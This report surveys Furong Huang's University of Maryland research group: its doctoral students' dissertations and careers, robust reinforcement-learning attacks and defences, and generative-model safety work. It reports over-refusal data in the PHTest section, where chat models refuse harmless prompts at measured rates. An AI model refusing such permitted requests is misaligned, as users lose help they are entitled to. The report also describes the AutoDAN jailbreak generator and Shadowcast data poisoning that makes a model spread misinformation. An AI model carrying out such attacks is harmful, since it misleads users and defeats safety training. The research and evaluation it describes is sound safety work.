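# Furong Huang's doctoral students and their influence on trustworthy machine learning and robust reinforcement learning

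## The research group and where its doctoral students went

Furong Huang is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, College Park. Her research group works on trustworthy machine learning, the study of whether trained models keep behaving well when conditions change or somebody attacks them, and on sequential decision-making, where a program must choose one action after another. Huang earned a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Irvine, in 2016, then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, according to *Furong Huang*, a biography on the website of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences. She became an assistant professor at Maryland in 2017 and an associate professor with tenure on 1 July 2024, according to a mirrored copy of her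 website.

A machine learning paper's first author has normally done most of the work, and in this group is usually a doctoral student. Of the six students most relevant to this report, Yanchao Sun and Yongyuan Liang worked on agents that withstand tampering, Bang An and Sicheng Zhu on safety tests of generative models, and Yuancheng Xu and Souradip Chakraborty on fitting language models to people's preferences.

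### Basic terms

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation (the state), takes an action, and gets a number (the reward). It chooses actions using a policy π, which gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts π to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of all rewards, with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes earlier rewards count for more.

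A trained policy can fail when its inputs change slightly. Suppose an attacker shifts each of a robot's sensor readings, so that the policy receives s̃ when the true state is s. The attacker keeps the difference within a small bound, ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε. This attack, called a state perturbation, changes the policy's observation but not the state itself. The policy therefore picks an action suited to s̃ when the robot is in s, and the errors can accumulate over hundreds of steps. Robust RL methods train policies to keep earning reward when someone tampers with their observations, messages or actions.

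The remaining terms apply to generative models, which produce text or images. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer one anyway. A false refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to kill a computer process, because it resembles a harmful one. A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer puts into generated text or images so that a detector can recognise them as machine-made. It is only useful if it survives cropping, compression and deliberate attempts to remove it.

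Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers show people pairs of answers from a language model, record which one they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answers higher. In the standard version, the reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to answer y for request x, and developers assume that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Developers can use the scores in two ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its answers score well. Test-time alignment uses the scores to steer each answer as the language model produces it, without changing the weights.

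### The students and their dissertations

The table gives the six students in order of graduation. Huang is the only adviser on record for the first four.

| Student | Dissertation | Date | Main contribution | First documented post | Latest documented post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yanchao Sun | *Towards Robust and Adaptable Real-World Reinforcement Learning* | Defended 14 April 2023 | Attacks on RL agents, and training that withstands them | JPMorgan AI Research | Apple (March 2026) |
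| Bang An | *Building Reliable AI under Distribution Shifts* | Defended 31 March 2025 | WAVES, a test of image watermarks | None | None |
| Sicheng Zhu | *The Many Faces of Generalization* | 2025 | AutoDAN, a generator of readable jailbreak prompts | None | None |
| Yuancheng Xu | *Aligning AI with Human Values* | 2025 | GenARM, a reward model for test-time alignment | Eyeline Labs (October 2025) | Eyeline Labs |
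| Souradip Chakraborty | *Principled Frameworks for AI Alignment* | Defended 15 April 2026 | MaxMin-RLHF, training for people whose preferences conflict | None | None |
| Yongyuan Liang | None yet | – | Robust RL that needs no attacker during training | – | Doctoral student (April 2026) |

In the defence talk for *Towards Robust and Adaptive Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2023) named two gaps between RL in simulators and RL in the world: trained agents break under small disturbances, and they need retraining whenever the environment changes. Later researchers took up the robustness half of the thesis. Sun interned at JPMorgan under Sumitra Ganesh in 2021, and the bank's AI research arm then became her first employer, according to her own page.

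That page stops in July 2023. The next evidence is the title page of *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which lists Apple as Sun's affiliation. *CHIMERA* is a set of 9,225 synthetic problems for training language models to reason, about half of them in mathematics. Training on it raised a small model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 65.8% to 70.1%. The training still uses reinforcement learning, but without an attacker. The same shift appears in ML Anthology's publication list, *Sun, Yanchao*, where the robust RL papers end in 2024 and the later papers with outside teams deal with preference training, formal proofs and checklists as a replacement for reward models.

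The common theme of *Building Reliable AI under Distribution Shifts* (An, 2025) is distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An applied the idea first to fairness and image classification, and later to safety. The safety work consists of the watermark benchmark, a method for generating harmless prompts that look harmful, and a study of language models that retrieve documents before answering. The study found that retrieval can introduce new safety risks, although people had hoped it would make answers more dependable.

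An was on the research staff of IBM Research China before the doctorate, according to *Towards AI Alignment*, the University of Maryland's notice of an earlier examination. In the dissertation, An thanks mentors from internships at Bloomberg, Capital One, Google Brain and Microsoft Research. No reliable page lists a position for An since the defence. KAUST's *Bang An* describes a different researcher, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, who also works on language models and reinforcement learning. An affiliation beside "Bang An" on a recent paper is therefore not proof of where the Maryland researcher went, unless something else links that author to Maryland.

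Sicheng Zhu's dissertation overlaps heavily with An's. Both contain a theory of which data transformations help a model generalise, an image classifier called PerceptionCLIP, and the generator of harmless prompts that look harmful, so crediting the theses separately would count these projects twice. Zhu's thesis, *The Many Faces of Generalization* (Zhu, 2025), differs from An's in its work on attacks. AutoDAN uses the target model's gradients to write jailbreak prompts that a person can read. AdvPrefix automatically selects the opening words that an attack tries to force into each target model's answer. Zhu's position since graduating is also undocumented.

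Xu's degree was in applied mathematics. *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Xu, 2025) follows a model from training to its long-term effects. The part on training shows how an attacker can tamper with the training data of a model that reads images and text so that the model spreads coherent misinformation. Later parts cover making image classifiers harder to fool, using reward models to steer frozen language models, and dealing with biases that accumulate over repeated decisions.

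By October 2025 Xu was at Eyeline Labs, according to the title page of *Virtually Being* (Xu, Xian and colleagues, 2025). The work is for film production and is not safety research. The team recorded performers with two rigs, one with 75 cameras for the face and one with 160 for the whole body, and fine-tuned video models so that a character stays recognisable as the virtual camera moves around it.

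Of the six theses, Chakraborty's is the closest to alignment in the usual sense of making a model act as people want. The first half covers methods that change the model's weights. Chakraborty (2026) argued in *Principled Frameworks for AI Alignment* that a single reward model cannot represent people who want incompatible things. MaxMin-RLHF addresses this with an idea from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The second half covers steering the model at test time, including IMMUNE, a method that defends against jailbreaks by applying safety constraints as the model generates each answer. The thesis defence notice does not list an adviser. Huang and Dinesh Manocha, who also sat on Sun's examining committee, co-wrote *Transfer Q-star*, one of the thesis's main papers, which is consistent with joint supervision but does not establish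 it. No page documents a job after the doctorate.

Liang is the only one of the six without a recorded thesis defence. Liang's web page from early 2025 lists Huang as adviser. A newer version, which survives as a mirrored copy with news up to April 2026, describes Liang as still a doctoral student and looking for a full-time job after research stints at NVIDIA, Adobe and Microsoft Research. Liang shared first authorship with Sun on a robust RL paper in 2022 and led another in 2024.

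Several other students have finished their doctorates. Tahseen Rabbani graduated in May 2024, spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Yale and then took a second postdoctoral position in Chicago, according to the University of Chicago. Ruijie Zheng, whom Huang advised jointly with Hal Daumé III, defended *Towards Generalist Embodied Agents via Representation Learning* (2025) on 31 October 2025. Mucong Ding completed *Enhancing Machine Learning through Data-Centric Approaches* (2025), and Xiyao Wang defended *Steering Foundation Models toward Reliability and Efficiency* (2026) in January 2026. No position after the doctorate is documented for Zheng, Ding or Wang.

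### Where the graduates work

Only three graduates have documented posts. Sun and Xu are in industry, and Rabbani is in academia. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but the split is consistent with Huang's October 2024 announcement that seven of the group's students were on the job market and six wanted jobs in industry.

Both industrial posts came through contacts the students already had. Ning Yu of Eyeline Labs, a co-author of *Virtually Being*, had earlier written a data-poisoning paper with Xu, Sun and Huang. The group had more ties to JPMorgan, which gave Huang faculty research awards in 2019, 2020 and 2022 and employed Sun. Xu arranged an internship there for the summer of 2024, and Ganesh, Sun's former supervisor at the bank, is a co-author of GenARM.

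None of the three has a job that is plainly about AI safety. Sun trains reasoning models, Xu makes tools for film-makers, and Rabbani spent a year at Yale working on medical and pharmaceutical uses of machine learning. These three cases don't show that the group's graduates tend to leave AI safety, because the current jobs of An, Zhu and Chakraborty, whose dissertations contain the most safety work, are unknown.

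### The turn towards robotics

The group's research has also shifted toward robotics. Huang's ICLR biography, from when she was an assistant professor, lists her fields as statistical and trustworthy machine learning, foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and reinforcement learning. The list does not include robotics. Her current faculty page, University of Maryland's *Furong Huang*, describes "a strong emphasis" on foundation models for robotics, and the University of Maryland's *Faculty Directory* lists them as a central focus of her current work.

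The students' work moved in the same direction. Zheng's dissertation is entirely about robot learning. One of its methods, TraceVLA, gives a robot's control model an image of the robot's recent path, because models trained mostly on images and text from the internet are poor at turning images into movements. Liang is joint first author of the TraceVLA paper. In early 2025, Liang's page still listed trustworthy AI among current interests. The 2026 version mentions robustness in the past tense and lists multimodal models and world models, which predict how a scene will change, first.

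Safety work continued alongside this. In April 2025, Huang gave talks on watermark robustness, world models, aligning AI "on the fly" and test-time methods for trustworthy agents. But work on robust RL declined, because Sun had left and Liang and Zheng, who had both co-authored the early papers, had turned to robots and multimodal models.

### Kinds of evidence for influence

Showing that the group influenced others requires first defining who counts as an outsider. Sun's publication list has 34 entries, including workshop versions, and Huang co-authored 27 of them. Liang, Xu and Chakraborty also appear on the list. When one of these people uses another's method, the group is continuing its own work. Huang's website lists uses of her research ranging from controlling power grids to designing painkillers, but it names no users, so these uses cannot be checked.

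A citation is the weakest evidence of influence on researchers outside the group. They often cite several earlier works together to show that a problem exists, which they can do without running any of the code.

Using earlier work as a baseline takes more effort, because researchers have to run an older method, or train on an older dataset, to compare it with their own. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on three rival datasets, and each left it worse than before on every test. So a well-known baseline can still do badly. Its score also depends on how carefully the researchers making the comparison set it up, and they have a reason to want a low score.

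A benchmark becomes a standard test when researchers with no stake in it report scores on it because readers expect them. *CHIMERA* uses GPQA-Diamond, which other researchers made, as a standard test. Such a benchmark influences what a field tries to improve, even when nobody borrows a method from its makers.

Extension means that outsiders build a new method from an existing one. The clearest sign is a borrowed detail, because it shows that they read beyond the abstract. Xu and colleagues adopted the design of an earlier system called AC3D for camera control, including its rule of applying the camera signal only during the first 40% of the steps in which the model turns noise into video.

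The last kind is a company's use of a method to assess a model it releases, which brings the method into product decisions. In April 2026, Huang's website announced that Meta had adopted PropensityBench, the group's test of AI agents, for its model Muse Spark. Because the announcement comes from the test's makers, Meta's own documents would be needed to establish whether the company made real use of the test or only mentioned it. The relevant evidence would be what those documents report and whether the result affected the release.

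## Reinforcement learning that withstands attack, 2020 to 2024

The group's work on robust RL uses an existing attack model from other researchers. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised the state perturbation as an adversary ν that replaces each observation s with ν(s), a state from an allowed set B(s), usually a ball of radius ε around s. The model fits both a hacked sensor and an inaccurate one whose errors happen to be the worst possible.

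Against a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is an RL problem in its own right, with the victim's losses as the reward. Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which no policy based on the current observation alone is best in every state, so an optimal robust policy need not exist. They settled for a bound. The worst adversary can lower the expected total reward by at most

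α · max D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), taken over all states s and all ŝ in B(s),

where D_TV measures how far the agent's action probabilities move when it sees ŝ instead of s. Their defence therefore penalises the policy during training if small changes in the observation change its actions. Applied to PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used RL algorithm), it is called SA-PPO. The bound itself is very loose. For γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while the discounted total can never exceed 100 times the largest reward. The penalty is a sensible heuristic more than a guarantee.

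Zhang also led a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which used RL to train the adversary, an attack now known as SA-RL. Its defence, called ATLA, trained the agent and the adversary in alternation. Huang's students set out to improve on both the attack and the defence.

### PA-AD: a cheaper search for the worst attack

Simple attacks treat each step separately, for instance by making the agent's best action less likely, so they can miss a series of perturbations that leads the agent into a trap over many steps. SA-RL accounts for later steps, but it has to learn a whole perturbed observation at each step. In an Atari game, that observation is an image with thousands of pixel values.

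Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, started from the fact that changing what an agent sees amounts to changing its policy. If the attacker turns s into s̃, the agent behaves in s as though its policy there were π(·|s̃). Their attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), divides the work accordingly:

1. The director, a policy trained by RL, looks at the state and picks a direction â in which to push the victim's action probabilities. The direction has one number per action, and the numbers sum to zero because the probabilities must still sum to one.
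2. The actor, which needs no training, searches the ball around s for the observation s̃ that makes ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖ as large as possible while π(s̃) − π(s) points along â.
3. The victim acts on s̃, and the director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

If the victim always takes its highest-scoring action, the director chooses the action the victim should be tricked into taking. For robots, whose actions are continuous, the actor looks for the observation that brings the victim's action closest to the director's target.

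This takes less computation because Atari games have at most 18 actions. The director plays the game only to learn, by trial and error, which mistakes most reduce the victim's long-run reward. The actor uses the victim's network to work out which pixels to change, without playing the game. But the attacker must have the victim's weights, which SA-RL does not require.

Sun and colleagues proved that an optimal director produces the strongest attack possible within ε. A director trained for a limited time may not reach that optimum, and their results show both the method's strength and this limitation. The table gives average scores for undefended agents, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

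| Task | No attack | Best hand-designed attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (Atari) | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner (Atari) | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d (MuJoCo) | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (MuJoCo) | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Given the same number of training steps on the Atari games, SA-RL did almost no damage, while PA-AD drove the Pong agent to the lowest possible score. The gap was smaller in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for walking and running robots. SA-RL was the stronger attack on HalfCheetah, whose state has 17 numbers, and PA-AD's lead was largest on Ant, whose state has 111.

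The defence PA-ATLA replaces SA-RL with PA-AD in the alternating training. Under PA-AD attack on Ant, PA-ATLA scored 2,986, compared with 220 for ATLA and −1,296 for SA-PPO, but PA-ATLA had trained against that attack. Under SA-RL attack on Hopper, PA-ATLA scored 1,529, below ATLA's 1,772.

### WocaR-RL: robust training without an attacker

Alternating training requires extra interaction with the environment because the attacker needs its own experience. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) removed the attacker from training with a method called WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust RL).

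RL algorithms commonly estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. WocaR-RL learns a second, pessimistic Q with this update, the worst-attack Bellman operator:

(T^π Q)(s, a) = E over s′ ∼ P(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ · min Q(s′, a′) ], with the minimum over a′ in A_adv(s′, π)

A_adv(s′, π) = { a : π(s̃) = a for some s̃ with ‖s̃ − s′‖ ≤ ε }

P(s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state s′, and A_adv is the set of actions an attacker could make the policy take in s′. Liang and colleagues proved that repeated updates converge to the policy's value under the worst attack.

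The update needs only the actions that could follow from the attacker's observation s̃, not s̃ itself. WocaR-RL finds these actions by passing upper and lower bounds on the whole ball of observations through the network. If the bounds show that a motor command must stay between 0.3 and 0.6 whatever the attacker does, the update takes the worst command in that range, using experience the agent has already collected. The computed range is somewhat wider than the true one, so the pessimistic Q tends to be too low.

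Training then favours actions whose ordinary and pessimistic values are both high. It also keeps the SA-PPO penalty, but weights it by how much the choice of action matters in each state. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the paddle.

In the tests by Liang and colleagues, WocaR-RL with PPO beat PA-ATLA under the PA-AD attack on all four MuJoCo tasks: 4,269 to 3,840 on HalfCheetah, 2,722 to 2,248 on Walker2d, 3,164 to 2,986 on Ant and 2,579 to 2,521 on Hopper. The Hopper difference is well within the variation between episodes. WocaR-RL had a clearer advantage in training efficiency. Training on Hopper took 2.3 hours and 2 million steps, against 5.2 hours and 5 million steps for PA-ATLA, and training on Ant took 8.7 hours against 12.3. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent learned to hop on one leg, which may be overfitting to its attacker, while the WocaR-RL agent lowered its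 body.

WocaR-RL trained on Atari in about 18 hours, compared with 35 for the older penalty method and 17 for RADIAL, another defence based on network bounds. WocaR-RL had the best scores under PA-AD, but they were still far below its scores without an attack. In RoadRunner, its score fell from 44,156 to 8,239 when the attacker could change each pixel by 3/255 of its range. RADIAL's fell to 1,290.

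### Agents that receive false messages

A small ε makes sense for sensor noise but not for communication, where an attacker who controls a drone can send any message. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) allowed the attacker to change messages arbitrarily, but only fewer than half of the N − 1 messages that each agent receives in a system of N agents.

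Their defence is the ablated message ensemble. During training, an agent sees only k randomly chosen messages at each step. Once deployed, it runs the same policy on every possible subset of k messages, then takes the most common action if the actions are discrete or the median in each dimension if they are continuous.

In a group of nine agents, each agent receives 8 messages. If 2 of them are corrupted and k = 2, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain no false message. This meets the condition for continuous actions, which is that more than half of the subsets are clean. The median must then lie between the lowest and highest values that clean pairs produce. The guarantee fails if k = 3, because only 20 of 56 subsets are clean. It also fails if k = 2 and three messages are false, because only 10 of 28 pairs are clean.

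With discrete actions, a bad action can win the vote even when most pairs are clean. If the 15 clean pairs split eight to seven between two good actions and the 13 tainted pairs all vote for a bad one, the bad action wins. Sun and colleagues therefore require the winning action to have more than 13 votes, which the agent can check at every step. The guarantee for continuous actions doesn't rule out every bad action either. If some clean pairs output a left turn around an obstacle and others a right turn, the median may go straight into it.

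The tests used a food-collecting game with nine agents and an inventory simulation with ten distributors and 300 buyers. With one or two corrupted messages, the ensemble's rewards stayed close to those without an attack. Undefended agents, and agents trained against a learned attacker, sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages. The ensemble also beat both of these groups with three corrupted messages, where its guarantee no longer holds. It needs only one network, but runs it 28 times per decision in the nine-agent game.

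### Two revisions of the worst case

By 2023 the group had begun to question the attacker it had been defending against. In the standard model the attacker can push an observation as far as possible in one direction and then, a step later, as far as possible in the opposite direction. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, compared this to a wind that blows hard southeast at one moment and northwest at the next. They added a second limit, on how fast the perturbation can change:

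‖(s_t − s̃_t) − (s_{t+1} − s̃_{t+1})‖ ≤ ε̄

In most of their tests ε̄ was a fifth of ε. Every attack that meets this limit also meets the old one, so an agent that withstood the worst case under the old limit would also withstand the new attacks, but WocaR-RL agents did not. They tended to fall over to one side, and they did better when Liang and colleagues loosened the limit, probably because a strong attack is easier to learn in a smaller search space. If so, the earlier learned attacks, including PA-AD, had not been finding the worst case, and the robustness scores based on them were too high.

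Their own defence, GRAD, maintains growing collections of agents and attackers. It scores every pairing and computes an equilibrium, a mixture of agents and a mixture of attackers such that neither side gains by changing its own. It then trains a new agent against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the agents' mixture, adds both to the collections, and repeats. Under coupled perturbations of the state, GRAD scored on average 45% more than the strongest rival across five MuJoCo tasks. Its convergence proof assumes a fixed number of discrete actions, so it doesn't cover these tasks, where actions are continuous. The repeated rounds also bring back much of the computation that WocaR-RL had avoided.

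In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024), Liu, Deng, Sun, Liang and Huang questioned whether real attackers are as strong as the worst case. An attacker may succeed only some of the time, lack the computing power to find the best attack, or have to get past protected sensors. An agent prepared for the worst then gives up reward unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues proposed giving the agent several policies and letting it learn, while in use, which one works best against the attacker it is facing.

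They measured success by regret, the difference between the reward of the best single policy in hindsight and the reward the agent earned. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee low regret against every possible policy, so the agent chooses from a small set prepared in advance. Before each episode it draws a policy at random, and afterwards it gives more weight to policies that earned more. With K policies and T episodes of H steps, each step worth between 0 and 1, the average regret is at most 2H√(K log K / T), plus the gap between the best policy in the set and the best policy overall. For five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is still a fifth of the maximum reward.

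Training adds policies to the set one at a time and aims to leave out dominated policies, meaning those that a mixture of the others matches or beats against every attacker. In the worst case the set must be very large. Liu and colleagues found a problem with two states and two actions that needs 2^H policies. On the MuJoCo tasks, however, three policies were enough to beat the earlier defences, and the main results used five. On Walker2d under the PA-AD attack, the method scored 5,803 and WocaR-RL scored 2,722. With no attack, the scores were 6,319 and 4,156. WocaR-RL scored higher only on HalfCheetah under SA-RL. Training took about twice as long as it did for the earlier methods.

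### Results from other researchers

PA-AD has been used more widely than the other main method, WocaR-RL, and researchers use it to test new defences. WocaR-RL appears mostly as a baseline, and the most detailed retest of it is unfavourable. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) attacked WocaR-RL and SA-PPO agents with PA-AD, SA-RL and several simpler methods. The table compares the lowest score under any of these attacks with the lowest score the group reported in 2022.

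| Task | WocaR-RL, Liang and colleagues | WocaR-RL, 2025 retest | SA-PPO, Liang and colleagues | SA-PPO, 2025 retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,390 | 1,171 | 856 | 1,286 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 1,064 | 1,042 | 997 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 2,270 | 2,512 | 1,443 |
| Ant | 3,164 | 1,830 | −1,296 | 2,355 |

In a retest, WocaR-RL's worst-case scores were 42% to 61% lower than reported, depending on the task. The older SA-PPO, which WocaR-RL was meant to replace, did better on Hopper and Ant. CAR-PPO, the method proposed alongside the retest, scored 1,990 on Hopper.

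The two sets of tests probably used different trained agents, because the scores without any attack also differ, for example 4,069 versus 5,596 for WocaR-RL on Ant. Part of the drop may therefore come from differences in training rather than better attacks.

Similar figures in other papers are not always new evidence. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) also lists a worst score of 1,171 for WocaR-RL on Hopper, a 68% loss, but most of its figures for that agent match the retest's, so it is hard to count as a second trial. The comparison by Liu and colleagues likewise repeated the group's 2022 scores for WocaR-RL exactly.

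The retest also shows that PA-AD is not always the strongest attack. The lowest Hopper score for WocaR-RL came from robust SARSA, a hand-designed attack by Zhang and colleagues, while PA-AD left the same agent with 2,124. PA-AD's strength depends heavily on how its director learns. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which also used PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL as baselines, trained PA-AD with two RL algorithms, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic). One robust agent on Walker2d averaged 3,967 points against the PPO version and 281 against the SAC version, so testing with PPO alone would have made the agent look safe.

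Some papers use the name PA-AD for a different attack. *CIVA* (2026) includes PA-AD among its attacks on agents that see images and predict how their surroundings will change, but its version is a single learned policy that outputs the perturbation directly, without a director or actor. That is essentially SA-RL, the design that did almost no damage on Atari, so a low success rate for this version would be little evidence of how well the original works. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the director and actor correctly in its survey of earlier attacks.

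*TCRL* (2026) is the clearest case of outsiders building on the work. It adopts the limit on how fast a perturbation can change, in almost the same notation, but replaces the fixed ε̄ with one that adapts at each step. It applies this limit to constrained RL, where an agent must earn reward while keeping a quantity such as the number of collisions below a threshold.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticizes the use of a fixed ε, which PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL share. It argues that an attack of fixed strength is too destructive in some situations and too mild in others, and that some attacks make a task impossible even for the best policy. Agents trained with an attack strength that adapts to the situation were robust to a wider range of perturbations than agents trained at a fixed strength. This result supports the doubts Liu and colleagues raised about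 preparing only for the worst case, though the method solves the problem during training rather than during deployment.

### Simulators and deployed systems

One objection to all this work is that small perturbations in simulators reveal little about systems in use. This is largely right for the original Atari attacks. In Pong, PA-AD could change pixel values by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of the smallest change in brightness that an ordinary digital image can record. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the program, after the camera, and would also need a copy of the network's weights. Someone with that much access could probably change the actions directly. Later tests of Atari defences used limits of 1/255 and 3/255, which an image can record.

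Assuming that an attacker can change each pixel only slightly also leaves out attacks such as a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by a lot. Liang and colleagues acknowledged this by listing such patches as future work. This is less of a problem for the message ensemble, because it allows for any change to a minority of messages.

The best argument for the simulator work is that it covers ordinary sensor error as well as attack. A policy that survives the worst error within a sensor's margin also survives the typical one. Zhang and colleagues found that robust training improved performance in several environments even with no adversary present. But this evidence also comes from simulators, and the retests show that it is uncertain whether a policy survives the worst error. Adaptive defence is also hard to use on real robots, because Liu and colleagues' method needed up to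 800 episodes to settle on the best policy, and a real robot can't fall hundreds of times while it adapts to an attacker.

There is no documented deployment of PA-AD, WocaR-RL, the message ensemble, GRAD or the adaptive defence. The inventory simulation is the closest to a commercial setting. Two JPMorgan researchers co-wrote the paper that includes it, but the paper reports no use by the bank.

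## Jailbreaks, false refusals and watermarks, from 2023

The group's approach is to look for inputs on which a trained model fails, and from 2023 An, Zhu, Xu and Chakraborty applied it to models that generate text and images. Attacking an RL agent had required its weights or access to the numbers inside its program, but anyone can send text to a chat model.

### Jailbreaks and poisoned training data

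Filters can catch automatic jailbreaks that look like gibberish. Sicheng Zhu's *AutoDAN* (2023) showed that automatic jailbreaks can also be readable, so these filters are not enough.

Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues, who are not part of Huang's group, published a different method called AutoDAN in the same month, and later a successor, AutoDAN-Turbo. The subtitle of Zhu's AutoDAN paper begins "Interpretable Gradient-Based", while Liu's begins "Generating Stealthy". A results table that lists only "AutoDAN" could refer to either method, so it is evidence of Zhu's influence only if it cites Zhu's paper. One clear use of Zhu's version is in a paper from Huang's own group, *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which adapted it to build a test of false refusals called PHTest and cited Liu's version separately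 as a possible alternative. It is unclear whether any major outside benchmark uses Zhu's version.

A jailbreak needs a user who wants the forbidden answer, whereas *Shadowcast* (2024), the data-tampering attack from Xu's thesis, can affect ordinary users. Each planted text matches its image, so a person checking the training data sees nothing wrong, but the trained model gives misleading answers to harmless questions.

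### PHTest and the cost of refusing too much

Safety training can also make a model refuse too often. Google withdrew a portrait feature from its Gemini model after users complained that it refused harmless requests. In 2024 the public tests for this problem had only 200 to 300 prompts each, and most relied on an alarming word, such as "kill" in "how to kill a mosquito".

An and colleagues generated prompts automatically. Their search looked for a prompt q that maximises

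log π(q | context) + β · log π(refusal | q)

where π is the probability that a language model assigns to a piece of text. The first term is high when q reads like something a user would ask, and the second is high when the model is likely to reply with its stock refusal. The weight β has to be moderate. If it is too small, the model simply answers the prompts, and if it is too large, many of the prompts are harmful. A middle range works because models tend to be less certain when they refuse a harmless lookalike. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from XSTest, an older hand-written test, Llama 2 gave the harmful one the higher refusal probability 79% of the time.

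An and colleagues ran the search on three small open models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They used GPT-4 to discard incoherent prompts and labelled the rest by hand. After removing the harmful ones, they had 3,260 prompts: 2,069 harmless and 1,191 controversial. A prompt was controversial if its harm depended on a disputed definition or on what the user intended. Refusing a harmless prompt is a mistake, but a developer may deliberately have a model refuse controversial ones.

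They then tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Claude 2.1 refused 70% of the harmless prompts, Claude 3 Haiku 44%, Claude 3 Sonnet 34% and Claude 3 Opus 21%. XSTest, which is smaller, had not shown the improvement from Claude 2.1 to Haiku and Sonnet.

An and colleagues compared these rates with how often jailbreaks succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of attacks. No model was best on both measures. Claude 2.1 resisted jailbreaks best but had the most false refusals. The larger version of Llama 3.1 refused 6% of harmless prompts, against 27% for the smaller one, but was less safe. Of the four jailbreak defences they tested, Circuit Breakers and a protective prompt called DPP raised false refusals considerably, while another protective prompt, RPO, did not.

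The RPO result suggests that the trade-off is not inevitable, and An and colleagues left open whether it is intrinsic to language models. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Llama and Mistral, because the search directly targeted three of the 20 models.

Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on ten public test sets to collect refusals for an experiment on persuasion. PHTest supplied 3,176 of the 7,664 prompts, more than any other set, and every prompt in Jordan's controversial category. Jordan, an outside researcher, used PHTest's separate label for controversial prompts as well as the prompts themselves.

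The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused. Two of the prompt sets, *OR-Bench* and FalseReject, are alternatives to PHTest. *OR-Bench* has 80,000 automatically generated prompts, and Jordan used its hard subset. FalseReject is a later set from Amazon, with 16,000 queries, according to *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025).

| Model | XSTest | PHTest, harmless | PHTest, controversial | OR-Bench, hard | FalseReject |
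|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 20.1 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

PHTest's harmless prompts no longer distinguish between the best models, though the controversial ones still do to some extent. The 2024 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable, because Jordan counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed. This rule is unlikely to explain a fall from 21% or more in the Claude 3 family to 1.5% in Opus 5. Developers may also have trained on PHTest, which has been public since 2024.

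The table leaves out requests that a provider's separate filter blocked. For Opus 5, the filter blocked another 3.3% of the harmless PHTest prompts and 12.4% of the controversial ones, so the model's own refusals were less than half of the cases in which a user got no answer.

OR-Bench's makers rewrote harmful requests until moderation models classified them as harmless, while An and colleagues checked their prompts by hand. Some refusals on OR-Bench may therefore be reasonable, so a higher refusal rate doesn't make it a better test.

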